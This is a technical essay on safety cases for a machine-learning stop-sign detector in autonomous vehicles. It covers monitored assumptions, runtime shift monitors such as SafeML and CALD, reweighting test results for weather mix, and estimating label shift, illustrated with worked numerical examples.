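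G4.3 is the claim that the design includes measures to limit the effect of the model's known weaknesses. These can include out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. The stop-sign detector's rejection of dark or noisy frames would also be one of these measures. The evidence should show what proportion of the remaining errors such a measure catches. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* calls this proportion "diagnostic coverage". Its sample analysis of a pedestrian detector lists only out-of-distribution detection against distributional shift, and lists nothing for the design stage.

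A monitored condition needs two more claims. G6.1 is the claim that technical measures can detect and mitigate weaknesses that emerge in service, including those due to shift. G6.2 is the same claim about procedures, such as recording data, restricting or halting use, and updating the model safely. For the fog, G6.1 would need evidence that the software recognises foggy frames, and G6.2 would need evidence that the operator can withdraw a vehicle within 24 hours. A monitored condition needs no new symbol in an ordinary argument diagram, because the premise stays in A1 or A2, and G6.1 and G6.2 support the statement that somebody will notice and respond if the premise fails.

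Placing the entries in the structure also exposes two common mistakes. The first is circular reasoning. If A1 is that the inputs in service resemble the test data, the argument already assumes what G3.1 is meant to establish, that the data are representative. The second is treating the claims as independent. In Burton and Herd's analysis of a pedestrian detector, an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian weakens G2.1. It also weakens G4.3, because engineers cannot identify out-of-distribution inputs until they have defined the distribution. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect all obstacles, human or not.

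### Deriving monitors from the argument

The procedure covers when a premise should become a monitored condition, but the writer still has to find out how each part of the argument could fail. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose going through the safety argument element by element before release and asking what could defeat each element in service. Each answer is a "challenge claim", for which the engineers identify the evidence that would show it to be true, then define a monitor, a criterion for judging its output, and a trigger. The paper offers this as an alternative to monitoring whatever information is available or relying on judgement alone, which it says engineers often do.

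Their example is the object detector of an autonomous vehicle. The claim is that the detector meets its safety requirement, and the challenge is that its performance in service does not. The monitor counts missed pedestrians across the fleet, the criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate more than 10% above the rate in the test results. A later change to the vehicle could defeat another claim, that the test platform represents the real vehicle, and the monitor for that claim is a notification of modifications. The full example has nine such entries, including one for a camera that has not been calibrated for more than six months and one for images that fall outside the test distribution.

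When a trigger fires, the responsible organisation examines every branch of the argument that refers to it. A high miss rate might mean that the tests were misleading, that the environment has changed (perhaps in only one region), or that the trigger was wrong. The organisation must then either rebut the challenge and record the rebuttal in the argument, or act. Actions range from lowering the speed limit to grounding the fleet.

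One of their sample rebuttals is that the trigger fired only once, in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. This is also a premise about the distribution of inputs, so it should go through the same procedure as the other premises. Otherwise an organisation could explain away a real shift by dismissing each incident as unusual.

The 10% trigger is also too loose for the stop-sign detector. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose it because their detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so a 10% rise in misses would still leave it within the limit. The stop-sign detector misses 4.7% of the test frames, and SR1 allows 5%. A 10% rise would bring the misses to 5.17%, so the alarm would come only after the detector had violated SR1. Misses are also difficult to count, because a detector that misses a pedestrian does not log the miss. Another sensor or a person has to discover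 it.

None of the nine entries monitors changes in the correct answers, although incident reports might eventually reveal one. The method can handle such a change if somebody thinks of it. For the stop signs, the challenge claim would be that the labelling instructions no longer match the law. The monitor would be the authorities' announcements, the criterion would be whether an amendment affects any sign the detector should report, and the trigger would be the amendment's publication. However, the method works through the elements written in the argument, so an analyst would think of this monitor only if the argument stated that the instructions match the law.

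Hawkins and Ryan Conmy present the example as an illustration and leave evaluation of the monitors in real operation to later work. For now, the method's main advantage is that it gives a reason for each monitor.

### How AMLAS and the Adelard templates handle change

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York, and apply it to the same stop-sign detector. AMLAS addresses change over time in its sixth stage, deployment. Engineers keep a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and distribution of inputs the model is likely to receive. Claim G6.4 is that a process running throughout the system's life will acceptably manage any violation of these assumptions.

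AMLAS divides monitoring into two kinds. Online monitoring checks whether the component meets its safety requirements in use, and the wider system must be able to recover if it doesn't, for instance by switching to an alternative. Offline monitoring looks for broader changes that call the requirements themselves into question. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, where deployment revealed that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

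AMLAS puts monitoring under the deployment claim and has engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues), gives monitoring and updating separate claims next to the main claim about the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues give change a more prominent place by separating, near the top of their argument, the claim that the system meets its requirements at deployment from the claim that it will continue to meet them. The second claim has three parts: the agreed changes are adequate, the organisation implements and deploys them correctly, and the organisation has the infrastructure to manage change. This infrastructure has to cope with events on different time scales, from a component failure to new legislation. They also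 recommend periodic reviews, in which staff might use hazard logs and incident reports to check whether assumptions about the frequency of hazards still hold.

The two methods complement each other on dataset shift. AMLAS is more specific about what to record, because it explicitly calls for assumptions about the input distribution. The Adelard templates are more specific about the organisation that must notice a change and respond. They also call for that organisation to weigh the risk of updating the system against the risk of leaving it alone. The amended traffic regulations would come under offline monitoring in AMLAS and under legislative change in the Adelard templates. Neither method specifies how large a shift must be before the test evidence stops applying. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and the verification evidence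 valid throughout a system's life.

One proposal is to use the assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log is only partial evidence, because engineers can use it to check that every recorded assumption has a monitor, but not that they recorded every assumption.

### Whether an assumption of stable data hides a deficit

A sceptical reviewer could object to using assumptions for dataset shift at all, because an assumption needs no support. A developer who cannot show that the data in service will resemble the test data could record "the data are stable" as an assumption, and this deficit, the largest gap in the argument, would look like a routine entry.

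The objection is correct about that wording. "The data are stable" does not say which data or for how long, so no observation would clearly contradict it, and nobody has the job of looking for one. A better assumption would be:

> Until 31 December 2027, no amendment gives the force of a stop sign to any sign that is not in the labelling instructions. Basis: as of 1 December 2026, the authorities have announced no such amendment. Owner: the operator's head of compliance. Next review: 1 June 2027.

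A reviewer can challenge this assumption by showing that the announcements include an amendment the developer overlooked, that the head of compliance has never heard of the assumption, or that the review date has passed. The reviewer can also apply Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method directly, because it includes challenges to assumptions.

Still, naming an owner does not make the assumption more likely to be true. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* requires further arguments that the assumptions are valid and remain so in operation, though it does not develop them. It is therefore sensible to record a deficit next to the assumption and estimate the effect if it is false. In the earlier example, an amendment that affected 4% of the relevant frames lowered the detection rate to about 91.5%. If the vehicle can't tolerate that, the assumption is not enough on its own. The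 operator has to watch for amendments, or the designers have to give the vehicle another way to find the signs, such as a map.

A review date is useful even if the environment stays the same. Burton and Herd point out that an assumption can also lose its validity because engineers learn more about the environment from experience in the field, in which case it may have been false from the start.

### Signs of a bad choice

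An unmonitored assumption often looks harmless because it describes normal behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of assuming that pedestrians always use the dedicated crossings. People might stop using the crossings because autonomous vehicles always give way to pedestrians. A reviewer can look for assumptions without an owner or a review date and ask what would happen if each one were false.

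The opposite mistake is a monitor tied to no claim. Suppose the operator tracks the average brightness of the camera images, and it falls by 15%. If the argument does not mention brightness, nobody can say which claim to doubt or whether to stop the vehicle. After a few such alarms, the staff will probably ignore them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) extends a safety-case tool, AdvoCATE, to link each indicator explicitly to claims, assumptions, requirements or evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also requires "safety performance indicators", which record potential violations of safety claims. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) found no published pattern for arguing that such monitors keep a safety case valid.

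Another bad choice is to support a claim about the future with only past data. Last year's logs can support a statement about last year's fog, but "Fog will remain below 11.8%" also covers next year, and that part needs a monitored condition. A monitor may also be too slow. If the operator compares the labels with the law only once a year, the detector could run at 91.5% for almost twelve months before anyone noticed.

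The most misleading choice is a monitor that cannot detect the failure it is supposed to cover. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes a rule that raises confidence in the argument while no indicator is violated and lowers it immediately after a violation. The rule is reasonable if the indicators respond to the relevant failures. Suppose, however, that the only indicator is the share of foggy frames, and the authorities amend the regulations during a clear summer. No violation would occur, and the calculated confidence would rise each month while the detector missed 4% more of the stop signs than before.

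## Recording covariate shift

The limit of 11.8% foggy frames was easy to derive because the earlier example had only two kinds of weather and known detection rates for both. A real record must also include the source and precision of such rates, and which input changes a monitor would detect. The next example adds rain and uses new invented figures. It covers only frames that contain a stop sign. Under SR1, the detector may miss the sign in 5% of them.

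| Weather | Miss rate | Share of test frames | Share of frames in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| Rain | 6% | 15% | 25% |
| Fog | 20% | 5% | 15% |

In the test, the detector misses 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.5% of frames. In service, it misses 0.60 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.15 × 20% = 5.7%, which exceeds the limit even though the model is unchanged.

### Reweighting the test results

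A developer can calculate the 5.7% before release by reweighting the old test frames using a forecast of the weather. Each frame gets a weight equal to its condition's share in service divided by that condition's share in the test. The weights are 0.75 for clear frames, 1.67 for rainy ones and 3 for foggy ones, so a missed foggy frame counts as three misses.

Reweighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted frames now decide much of the result. The usual way to express the cost is the effective sample size. For 1,000 test frames with weights w, it is

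$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.75^2 + 150 \times 1.67^2 + 50 \times 3^2} \approx 760$$

So the reweighted result is roughly as precise as one from 760 frames with the right mix of weather. This is optimistic here, because the formula uses only the weights, and the foggy frames, of which there are only 50, have the largest weight and the least predictable outcome. Including the miss rates gives a 95% margin of about ±2.0 percentage points, which is what about 515 frames with the right mix would give. The predicted rate in service is therefore between 3.7% and 7.7%, and the developer cannot yet say whether the detector meets SR1.

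Choosing the test frames by condition helps more than collecting more frames in the same mix. With about 410 clear, 290 rainy and 300 foggy frames, the total is still 1,000 but the margin falls to about ±1.3 points.

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that nobody tested. Suppose 2% of the frames in service show snow, replacing some of the fog, and the test had none. The weight for snow would be 2% divided by zero. This is a case of support mismatch. The tested conditions contribute 5.3% to the miss rate, and snow could add between 0 and 2 percentage points, so the developer can say only that the rate lies between 5.3% and 7.3%, before any sampling error. If the upper end of such a range is within the limit, the missing tests do not invalidate the argument. Otherwise the developer has to test in snow or keep the vehicle out of it.

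Reweighting also requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed. It treats the labels of the test frames as correct in service, so after a change in the law it would give a precise estimate of performance against outdated labels. The developer should record a reason for thinking that the labels still apply. For weather, the reason is that rain does not change which signs a driver must obey, though the record should exclude fog thick enough to hide the sign.

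The frames within each condition must also be about as difficult in service as in the test. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames in light fog and 30% in dense fog, and the test had equal numbers of each, which gives the 20% in the table. If four-fifths of the fog in service is dense, the miss rate in fog is 26% and the overall rate is 6.6% instead of 5.7%. The weight for fog would be correct, but the predicted miss rate would still be too low. Splitting fog into two categories solves this but leaves fewer test frames in each.

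### Coverage and robustness tests

Burton and Herd suggest several kinds of evidence for the claim that the test covers the relevant conditions (part of G3.1), including a policy for selecting data and an analysis of how well the data cover the defined input space and the conditions known to cause errors. They also want the test data to be independent of the training data.

A coverage analysis usually starts as a table of conditions, and the number of frames in each cell falls quickly as conditions are combined. If a fifth of the 50 foggy frames were taken at night and a third of those show a distant sign, only about three frames show a distant sign in fog at night, which is too few to estimate a miss rate. The analysis should report the number of frames in each combination that matters. The statement "the test set includes fog, night and distant signs" would be true here, but it would not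 show how few frames combine all three.

Besides weather, Hodge and colleagues list cameras that start producing blurred images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate as causes of covariate shift. They add that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, which leaves gaps in the dataset where a developer of a safety-critical system would want evidence.

Robustness tests can fill some of these gaps. The tester changes an existing frame in a controlled way and checks whether the detector still finds the sign. For fog, the tester could add artificial fog of increasing density to clear frames, whose labels are already known and stay correct because fog does not move the sign. This would give a miss rate for each level of visibility, which could then be reweighted by how often each level occurs on the planned routes. But artificial fog may not look like real fog, and Burton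 and Herd warn that synthetic data can leave unknown causes of error undetected. The tester can use the 50 real foggy frames to check the artificial ones. If the detector misses 20% of the real frames but only 12% of the artificial frames with the same visibility, the artificial fog is too easy.

Burton and Herd also mention formal verification, which can prove that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a particular sample. The distance might be measured as the largest change to any single pixel. Such a proof is good evidence about sensor noise but weak evidence about fog, which changes most pixels by a large amount. The method also does not yet scale to large models or input spaces.

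### Monitoring the inputs

All this evidence concerns a forecast of service conditions, so the record also needs a monitored condition. The monitors below need no labels from service, so they take few resources to run. They differ in what they compare and how many frames they need.

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The operator measures a feature, such as brightness, in the test frames and in recent frames. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves and calculates the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. If that probability is below a chosen level, such as 5%, the operator concludes that the distribution has changed. Another version trains a small classifier to tell test frames from recent ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing on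 frames it has not seen, the test has detected no difference.

With enough data, these tests react to changes that hardly matter. Suppose fog rises from 5.0% to 5.5% of frames at the expense of clear weather. This adds 0.09 points to the miss rate. With 100,000 independent frames in each sample, such a difference would arise by chance less than once in a million times, so the test would raise an alarm. (Running the test every day adds false alarms of its own.)

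Distance measures quantify how far the data have moved. SafeML, the best-known example in safety engineering, is a collection of measures that compare the cumulative distributions of training and service data. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how to use it. The software stores trusted data during training, fills a buffer with recent inputs and measures the distance between the two. If the distance is below a threshold, the system can accept the model's decision; otherwise, an operator may intervene. This approach relies on an earlier finding that accuracy tends to fall as the distance grows. That correlation helps in choosing what to monitor, but it does not establish the stop-sign detector's miss rate at a given distance.

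*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a classifier trained on German traffic signs, in a simulated platoon of vehicles that follow a human driver. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For example, if fog made every pixel ten grey levels brighter, the distance would be ten.

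Their software decides whether a distance is unusually large by repeatedly resampling the data and counting how often the resampled distance is at least as large as the observed one. It does this separately for red, green and blue. Their formula classifies an input as unreliable if the p-value for any one colour is 0.01 or less. However, according to a sentence next to the formula, all three colours must deviate, so anybody who copies the rule should check which version the software uses. A probabilistic model then combines the result with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. If the sign classifier seems unreliable, the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. Unlike a distance alone, this method includes a threshold and a response, which are most of what a monitored condition requires.

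An out-of-distribution detector scores each input separately, so it can respond to a single frame. A simple score is the model's confidence in its answer. Another is the input's average distance to the five most similar training examples, measured in the model's internal representation. Engineers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags a small share of familiar inputs, such as 5%.

These detectors are a natural choice for snow, but they may miss the shift in the weather example, where every kind of frame occurred in development and only the proportions have changed. A detector that had learned to accept fog could accept every frame while the miss rate rose from 3.5% to 5.7%. A two-sample test on a batch would detect the change in proportions, but it would be too slow for the first snowy frame. A record that covers both problems therefore probably needs both monitors.

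### Disagreement methods and CALD

The monitors described so far check for unusual inputs, while disagreement methods test whether the model's predictions on those inputs are fragile. Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains a small group of models to disagree with the original model on a batch of inputs from service while still fitting the development data. Disagreement is easier to produce on unfamiliar inputs, where the development data constrain predictions less. If the new models disagree with the original more often than they do on a familiar batch, Detectron reports a harmful shift.

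Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt this idea to prior-fitted networks. These are models for tabular data that receive a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without any retraining. Their method, CALD, works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled development examples, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of other development examples and record the model's predictions for them.
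3. Adjust the last part of the model for 50 steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchor and disagreement with the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the remaining error on the anchor, restore the model and repeat with new batches, 50 times in all.
5. In service, do the same with an unlabelled batch. Raise an alarm if the error on the anchor is lower than in about 95% of the earlier rounds.

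A low error on the anchor raises the alarm because it suggests that the batch is unlike the anchor. If the two are similar, pushing the model away from its predictions on the batch also damages its answers on the anchor. That push interferes less with accuracy on the anchor when the two differ, so the error there can fall.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two such networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. Seven datasets were tables, and the other seven were images or texts that another model had converted into numbers. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the smallest drop that their sample of 1,280 could distinguish from noise. Seven shifts were harmful and the other seven benign. The table gives simple averages of their results for CALD and four of the other monitors, each set to give false alarms on 5% of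 batches without a shift.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 89% | 9% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 86% | 14% |
| The model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (overlap with the main directions in the training data) | 76% | 64% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

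With the better of the two networks for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh, which involved heart patients at another hospital. But an operator normally has only one network, and the detection rate can depend heavily on which one. On tissue images from a new hospital, CALD detected every batch with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

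Results on benign shifts vary much more. CALD raised no alarm on any batch when the data changed from men's incomes to women's, a shift that raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. But it raised an alarm on nearly every batch when hospital admissions changed from emergency to elective, although accuracy rose there too. On average, CALD's advantage seems smaller than Nguyen and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it offers the best balance of all the monitors they tested. Checking the model's confidence caught as many harmful shifts as CALD with TabICL and avoided false alarms on benign ones nearly as often, while GradOrth avoided false alarms more often than either version of CALD.

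The weather shift raises misses by 2.2 points, which this benchmark would count as benign, so it would reward a monitor for raising no alarm even though SR1 would be broken. A developer who cites such results in a safety argument should check that the benchmark's definition of harm is at least as strict as the safety requirement.

### What CALD's theorem covers

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average error on the anchor is lower for shifted batches than for familiar ones, provided the shift is severe enough. They estimated that this condition failed on all ten datasets they tested, even for a shift that reduced a forest classifier's accuracy from 90% to 7%. They also measured the interference between the two goals directly and found the pattern the proof relies on in nine of the ten datasets. This finding makes the explanation of how CALD works more believable, but a safety argument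 should cite the test results as evidence, not the theorem.

With 50 rounds of calibration and a 5% level, CALD raises a false alarm on at most about 7% of batches from an unchanged distribution, provided its settings are fixed in advance. The results in the table do not meet this condition, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. With a single fixed rate, detection was about as good on average, and false alarms averaged between 6.4% and 6.8% under four kinds of stress, so the fixed version is the one to deploy. Its guarantee still does not apply to benign shifts, because they also change the distribution. CALD also does not cover concept shift, which its designers place out of scope.

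### Why a detected shift may be harmless

If the weather improves so that every frame in service is clear, the miss rate falls to 2.0%. One standard measure of the distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. By that measure, the change from the test mix to all-clear weather is 20 points, the same size as the change that raised the miss rate to 5.7%. A monitor that reports only this distance cannot distinguish the two changes.

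Nguyen and colleagues give a formula that shows what matters instead. In simplified notation, the change in the error rate is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{dev}}\big[(r-1)\,\ell\big]$$

where r is how many times as common an input is in service as in development, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Of 1,000 test frames, the detector misses 16 clear, 9 rainy and 10 foggy ones. The formula gives 16 × (−0.25) + 9 × 0.67 + 10 × 2 = 22 extra misses per 1,000 frames, which is the difference between 3.5% and 5.7%. The other 965 frames contribute nothing. A monitor without labels does not know which frames are the 35 misses, so it reacts to changes in all 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a monitor like theirs cannot respond only to harm.

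A variant of the monitor adds a second signal, a drop in the model's confidence, and raises an alarm only if both signals agree. In a test with TabPFN at a fixed learning rate, this increased the share of benign shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. But an overconfident model would suppress true alarms, so the value of the second signal depends on whether a missed alarm or a needless stop is more dangerous.

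For known conditions there is a more direct solution. The developer has already measured the miss rates, so the operator can monitor the predicted miss rate itself. With r and f now standing for the shares of rainy and foggy frames, it is

$$2\% + 4\% \times r + 18\% \times f$$

This gives 5.7% for the expected weather and 2.0% for clear weather, so it raises an alarm only for the change that matters. General-purpose shift detectors then need to cover only the changes for which nobody has a miss rate. An alarm from one of them is a reason to label some frames, but should not by itself count as proof that the detector has become unsafe.

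### When the detector's own effectiveness is uncertain

Since a miss rate of 5.7% is too high, the developer might decide that the vehicle should go into a safe state whenever its software recognises fog. The argument then depends on how many of the foggy frames the software recognises. If it recognised all of them, the detector would miss 3.2% of the remaining frames. If it recognised none, the miss rate would still be 5.7%. The software needs to recognise only about 31% of the foggy frames to bring the rate down to 5%.

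That figure assumes the sign detector does as well in unrecognised fog as in fog generally. If it misses the signs in half of the unrecognised foggy frames, the software has to recognise about 77% of all foggy frames. If the software recognised 45 of the 50 foggy test frames, the 95% interval for its true recognition rate is about 79% to 96%. Even the low end is just above the required 77%, though with almost no margin for errors in the other figures. This deficit can be quantified, and testing on more foggy frames would reduce it.

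An out-of-distribution detector for untested conditions is harder to support with evidence. Besides the problem of defining the distribution, Burton and Herd point out that such inputs are rare and that it is hard to establish which of the model's errors they cause. They recommend dedicated tests, including some with synthetic data, and experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs occur and whether they lead to errors. For instance, the developer could run the monitor on frames with artificial snow and count how many it flags. The result would be evidence about artificial snow, but much weaker evidence about a condition that nobody has thought of, so the developer should record the two separately.

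### A specimen record

This record assumes that the vehicle enters a safe state when its software recognises fog. The predicted miss rate covers every frame with a stop sign in which the vehicle is still driving itself, including foggy frames that the software fails to recognise as foggy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The planned routes have more rain and fog than the test frames. |
| Class | Covariate shift. The weather mix changes. P(Y\|X) stays fixed, because weather does not alter which signs have the force of a stop sign. The record excludes fog in which a person cannot see the sign. |
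| Claim | With last year's weather on the planned routes (60% clear, 25% rain, 15% fog), the detector misses at most 5% of the frames that SR1 counts. |
| Evidence | 1,000 test frames, reweighted. The software recognised 45 of 50 foggy frames. Predicted miss rate 3.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 4.8% if the software recognises exactly 90% of fog. |
| Assumption | The camera supplier will announce any change to image processing before delivery. Owner: head of procurement. Next review: 1 June 2027. |
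| Monitored condition | Predicted miss rate, recalculated daily from the last 30 days of frames taken within 80 metres of a mapped stop sign, with an allowance for unrecognised fog. Above 4.2%, the operator withdraws the vehicle from the wettest and foggiest routes within 24 hours. |
| Second monitored condition | Out-of-distribution score of each frame. Above the threshold fixed at release, the vehicle goes into a safe state and the operator sends the frame for labelling. |
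| Deficit 1 (mild) | The software may recognise as little as 79% of fog, and the fog it misses may be harder. If the detector misses half of those frames, the predicted rate is 4.9%. Action: label 200 more foggy frames before release. |
| Deficit 2 (severe) | British rain and fog may be harder for the detector than the weather in the German test frames. Action: drive the routes and label frames in each kind of weather before release. |
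| Deficit 3 (ignorance) | Nobody knows what share of untested conditions the out-of-distribution score would catch. Tests with artificial snow cover snow only. |

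## Recording prior-probability shift

The weather record covers only frames that contain a stop sign, so its entries would stay the same if the authorities put up twice as many signs. But the safety argument still depends on the number of signs, because engineers need it to derive the acceptable error rate and because it affects the chance that a reported sign is real.

### From misses per mile to an error rate

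SR1 is the result of such a derivation. According to Hawkins, an analysis of the whole vehicle first determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then estimate how many signs it will encounter over that distance, and divide:

$$\text{permitted miss rate per sign} = \frac{\text{permitted misses per 1,000 miles}}{\text{stop signs per 1,000 miles}}$$

Hawkins does not give the figures. The table assumes one permitted miss, and its last column follows a detector that misses 2% of signs.

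| Stop signs per 1,000 miles | Permitted miss rate per sign | Misses by a detector with a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 4 |

On roads with 200 signs, a detector designed for 50 misses four times as many as permitted, although its test report is still correct. Nobody could tell this from SR1, which specifies 95% of frames and 80 metres but no number of signs. The developer should therefore attach the expected count to SR1 as an assumption, with a source and an owner. A current map can support a claim about today's count but not next year's, which the authorities decide.

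The entry should also specify which miles the count covers. If half the fleet's mileage is on motorways without stop signs and the other half is on streets with 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the fleet average is 50 per 1,000 miles. Moving every vehicle to the streets would raise the average to 100, even if no signs were added.

SR1 is measured in frames, so engineers also have to convert signs into frames. Each sign appears in many frames, and the system architect decides how many detections the vehicle needs to respond safely. Whether 95% of frames is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. A detector could miss one frame in 20 at every sign, which would hardly matter. Or it could miss 2% of signs completely, perhaps because they are faded, and detect the rest in 97% of frames. Its overall rate would also be 95%, but it would already miss the maximum allowed, one sign in 50.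 Test reports should therefore include the number of missed signs as well as missed frames.

Counting signs also gives an earlier warning than counting misses. A vehicle that encounters 50 signs per 1,000 miles and misses 2% of them will encounter about 500 signs in 10,000 miles and miss about 10. If signs become a fifth more frequent, it will encounter about 600 over the same distance and miss about 12. The 100 extra signs are noticeable, but the two extra misses could easily be chance.

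### How many detections are real

Suppose the detector finds the stop sign in 95% of frames that contain one and reports a sign in 1% of frames that don't. These rates are roughly the limits in SR1 and in SR2, Hawkins's requirement on false detections. The table shows what happens over 100,000 frames if stop signs become ten times rarer.

| | Signs in 1% of frames | Signs in 0.1% of frames |
|---|---|---|
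| Frames with a sign | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct detections | 950 | 95 |
| Misses | 50 | 5 |
| False detections | 990 | 999 |
| Share of detections that are real | 49% | 9% |

The detector still meets both requirements in the last column. The same effect occurs in medical screening tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the less certain a positive result becomes.

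Whether this shift is harmful depends on the rest of the vehicle. The detector makes fewer errors, because misses fall from 50 to 5 and false detections rise by less than 1%. But the shift is dangerous if any component or person relies on the 49%. For example, engineers may have tuned the decision component to brake on a single detection because about half of all detections were real. A remote operator who has to confirm each detection may stop paying attention when ten out of eleven are false.

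If the errors in the two frames were independent, requiring a second detection would make 90% of double detections real, even with signs in only 0.1% of frames. But Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards as things the detector might misclassify as a stop sign, and a detector that misclassifies an advertising board in one frame is likely to do so in the next.

### Estimating the frequency without labels

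The earlier calculation with red patches also works on the detector's outputs. It lets an operator without labels estimate how common the signs have become, provided the two error rates stay the same. If π is the share of frames with a sign, the share of frames in which the detector reports one is

$$p = 0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - 0.01}{0.95 - 0.01}$$

When 1% of frames contain a sign, the detector reports a sign in 1.94% of all frames. If that rate rises to 2.88%, the formula gives π = 0.0188 / 0.94 = 2%, so the signs have become twice as common.

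Machine-learning papers often cite Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, for this method. Their motivating example is a model that learns to recognise pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have it, then in January reports it in 5%. Epidemiologists had used such an estimator in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting the paper, and papers on AI evaluation usually name it after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. According to Lipton and colleagues, the earlier papers lacked their proofs of how fast the error shrinks as the data grow, and did not deal with inputs as complex as images.

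With more than two classes, the calculation starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each output for each true class. For every output i,

$$q(\hat{y}=i) = \sum_j p(\hat{y}=i,\; y=j)\; w_j$$

where the left-hand side is how often the model gives output i in service, the probabilities in the sum come from labelled development data, and w_j is how many times as common class j is in service as in development. With 43 classes, this gives 43 equations for 43 unknown ratios.

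The method needs three things:

- P(X|Y) must be the same in service as in development. The model sees only the input, so if each class looks the same as before, the model gives each output equally often for that class.
- Every class that occurs in service must also have occurred in development.
- The matrix must be invertible, which fails if the model cannot tell two classes apart.

The developer can check only the last of these before release.

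The estimate also has a sampling error. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around every measured rate and keep every class ratio that values within those intervals could produce. To apply a simple version to the stop signs, suppose the developer measured the 95% on 1,000 frames and the 1% on 10,000, and the operator's 2.88% comes from another 10,000. Combining the unfavourable ends of the three 95% intervals gives a range for π of 1.4% to 2.6%. If the frames are independent and the error rates have not changed, the range should include the true value at least 85% of the time.

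### The same reading from other causes

Now suppose signs still occur in 1% of frames, but the false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 1.95%. The detector reports a sign in

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.0195 \times 0.99 \approx 2.88\%$$

of frames, exactly as before. The formula again gives 2%, which is twice the true figure, and the range of 1.4% to 2.6% does not even include the truth.

A change in the frequency of other signs can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose the detector mistakes one no-entry sign in ten for a stop sign. If no-entry signs go from 1% to about 11.5% of the frames without a stop sign, the false-positive rate rises to 1.95%, even though every kind of sign looks the same as before. The two-class formula cannot correct for this because it combines everything that isn't a stop sign, but the full confusion matrix can because it has a separate column for no-entry signs. Neither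 method can correct for a rise caused by a new advertising campaign with red octagons.

A change can also go completely unnoticed. Suppose the authorities double the number of signs, to 2% of frames, but put the new ones where parked vans often hide part of them, and the detection rate falls to 48%. The detector reports a sign in 0.48 × 2% + 1% × 98% = 1.94% of frames, the same as in development. So the estimate stays at 1%, while the share of frames with a missed sign rises about 21-fold, from 0.05% to 1.04%.

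The estimate depends on which kind of shift is assumed, even when the error rates are not in doubt. Under a covariate shift in the outputs, the share of real signs among the positive outputs and among the negative outputs would stay fixed, and the reading of 2.88% would imply signs in only about 1.5% of frames. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, also notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, and recommends choosing between the assumptions by causal direction.

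Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which the operator reweights the development frames to the estimated class frequencies and compares their features with those of the frames from service. A difference larger than sampling error means that P(X|Y) has probably changed. The check might reveal the red octagons if the chosen features distinguish them from signs. Like any check without labels, it cannot rule out every change.

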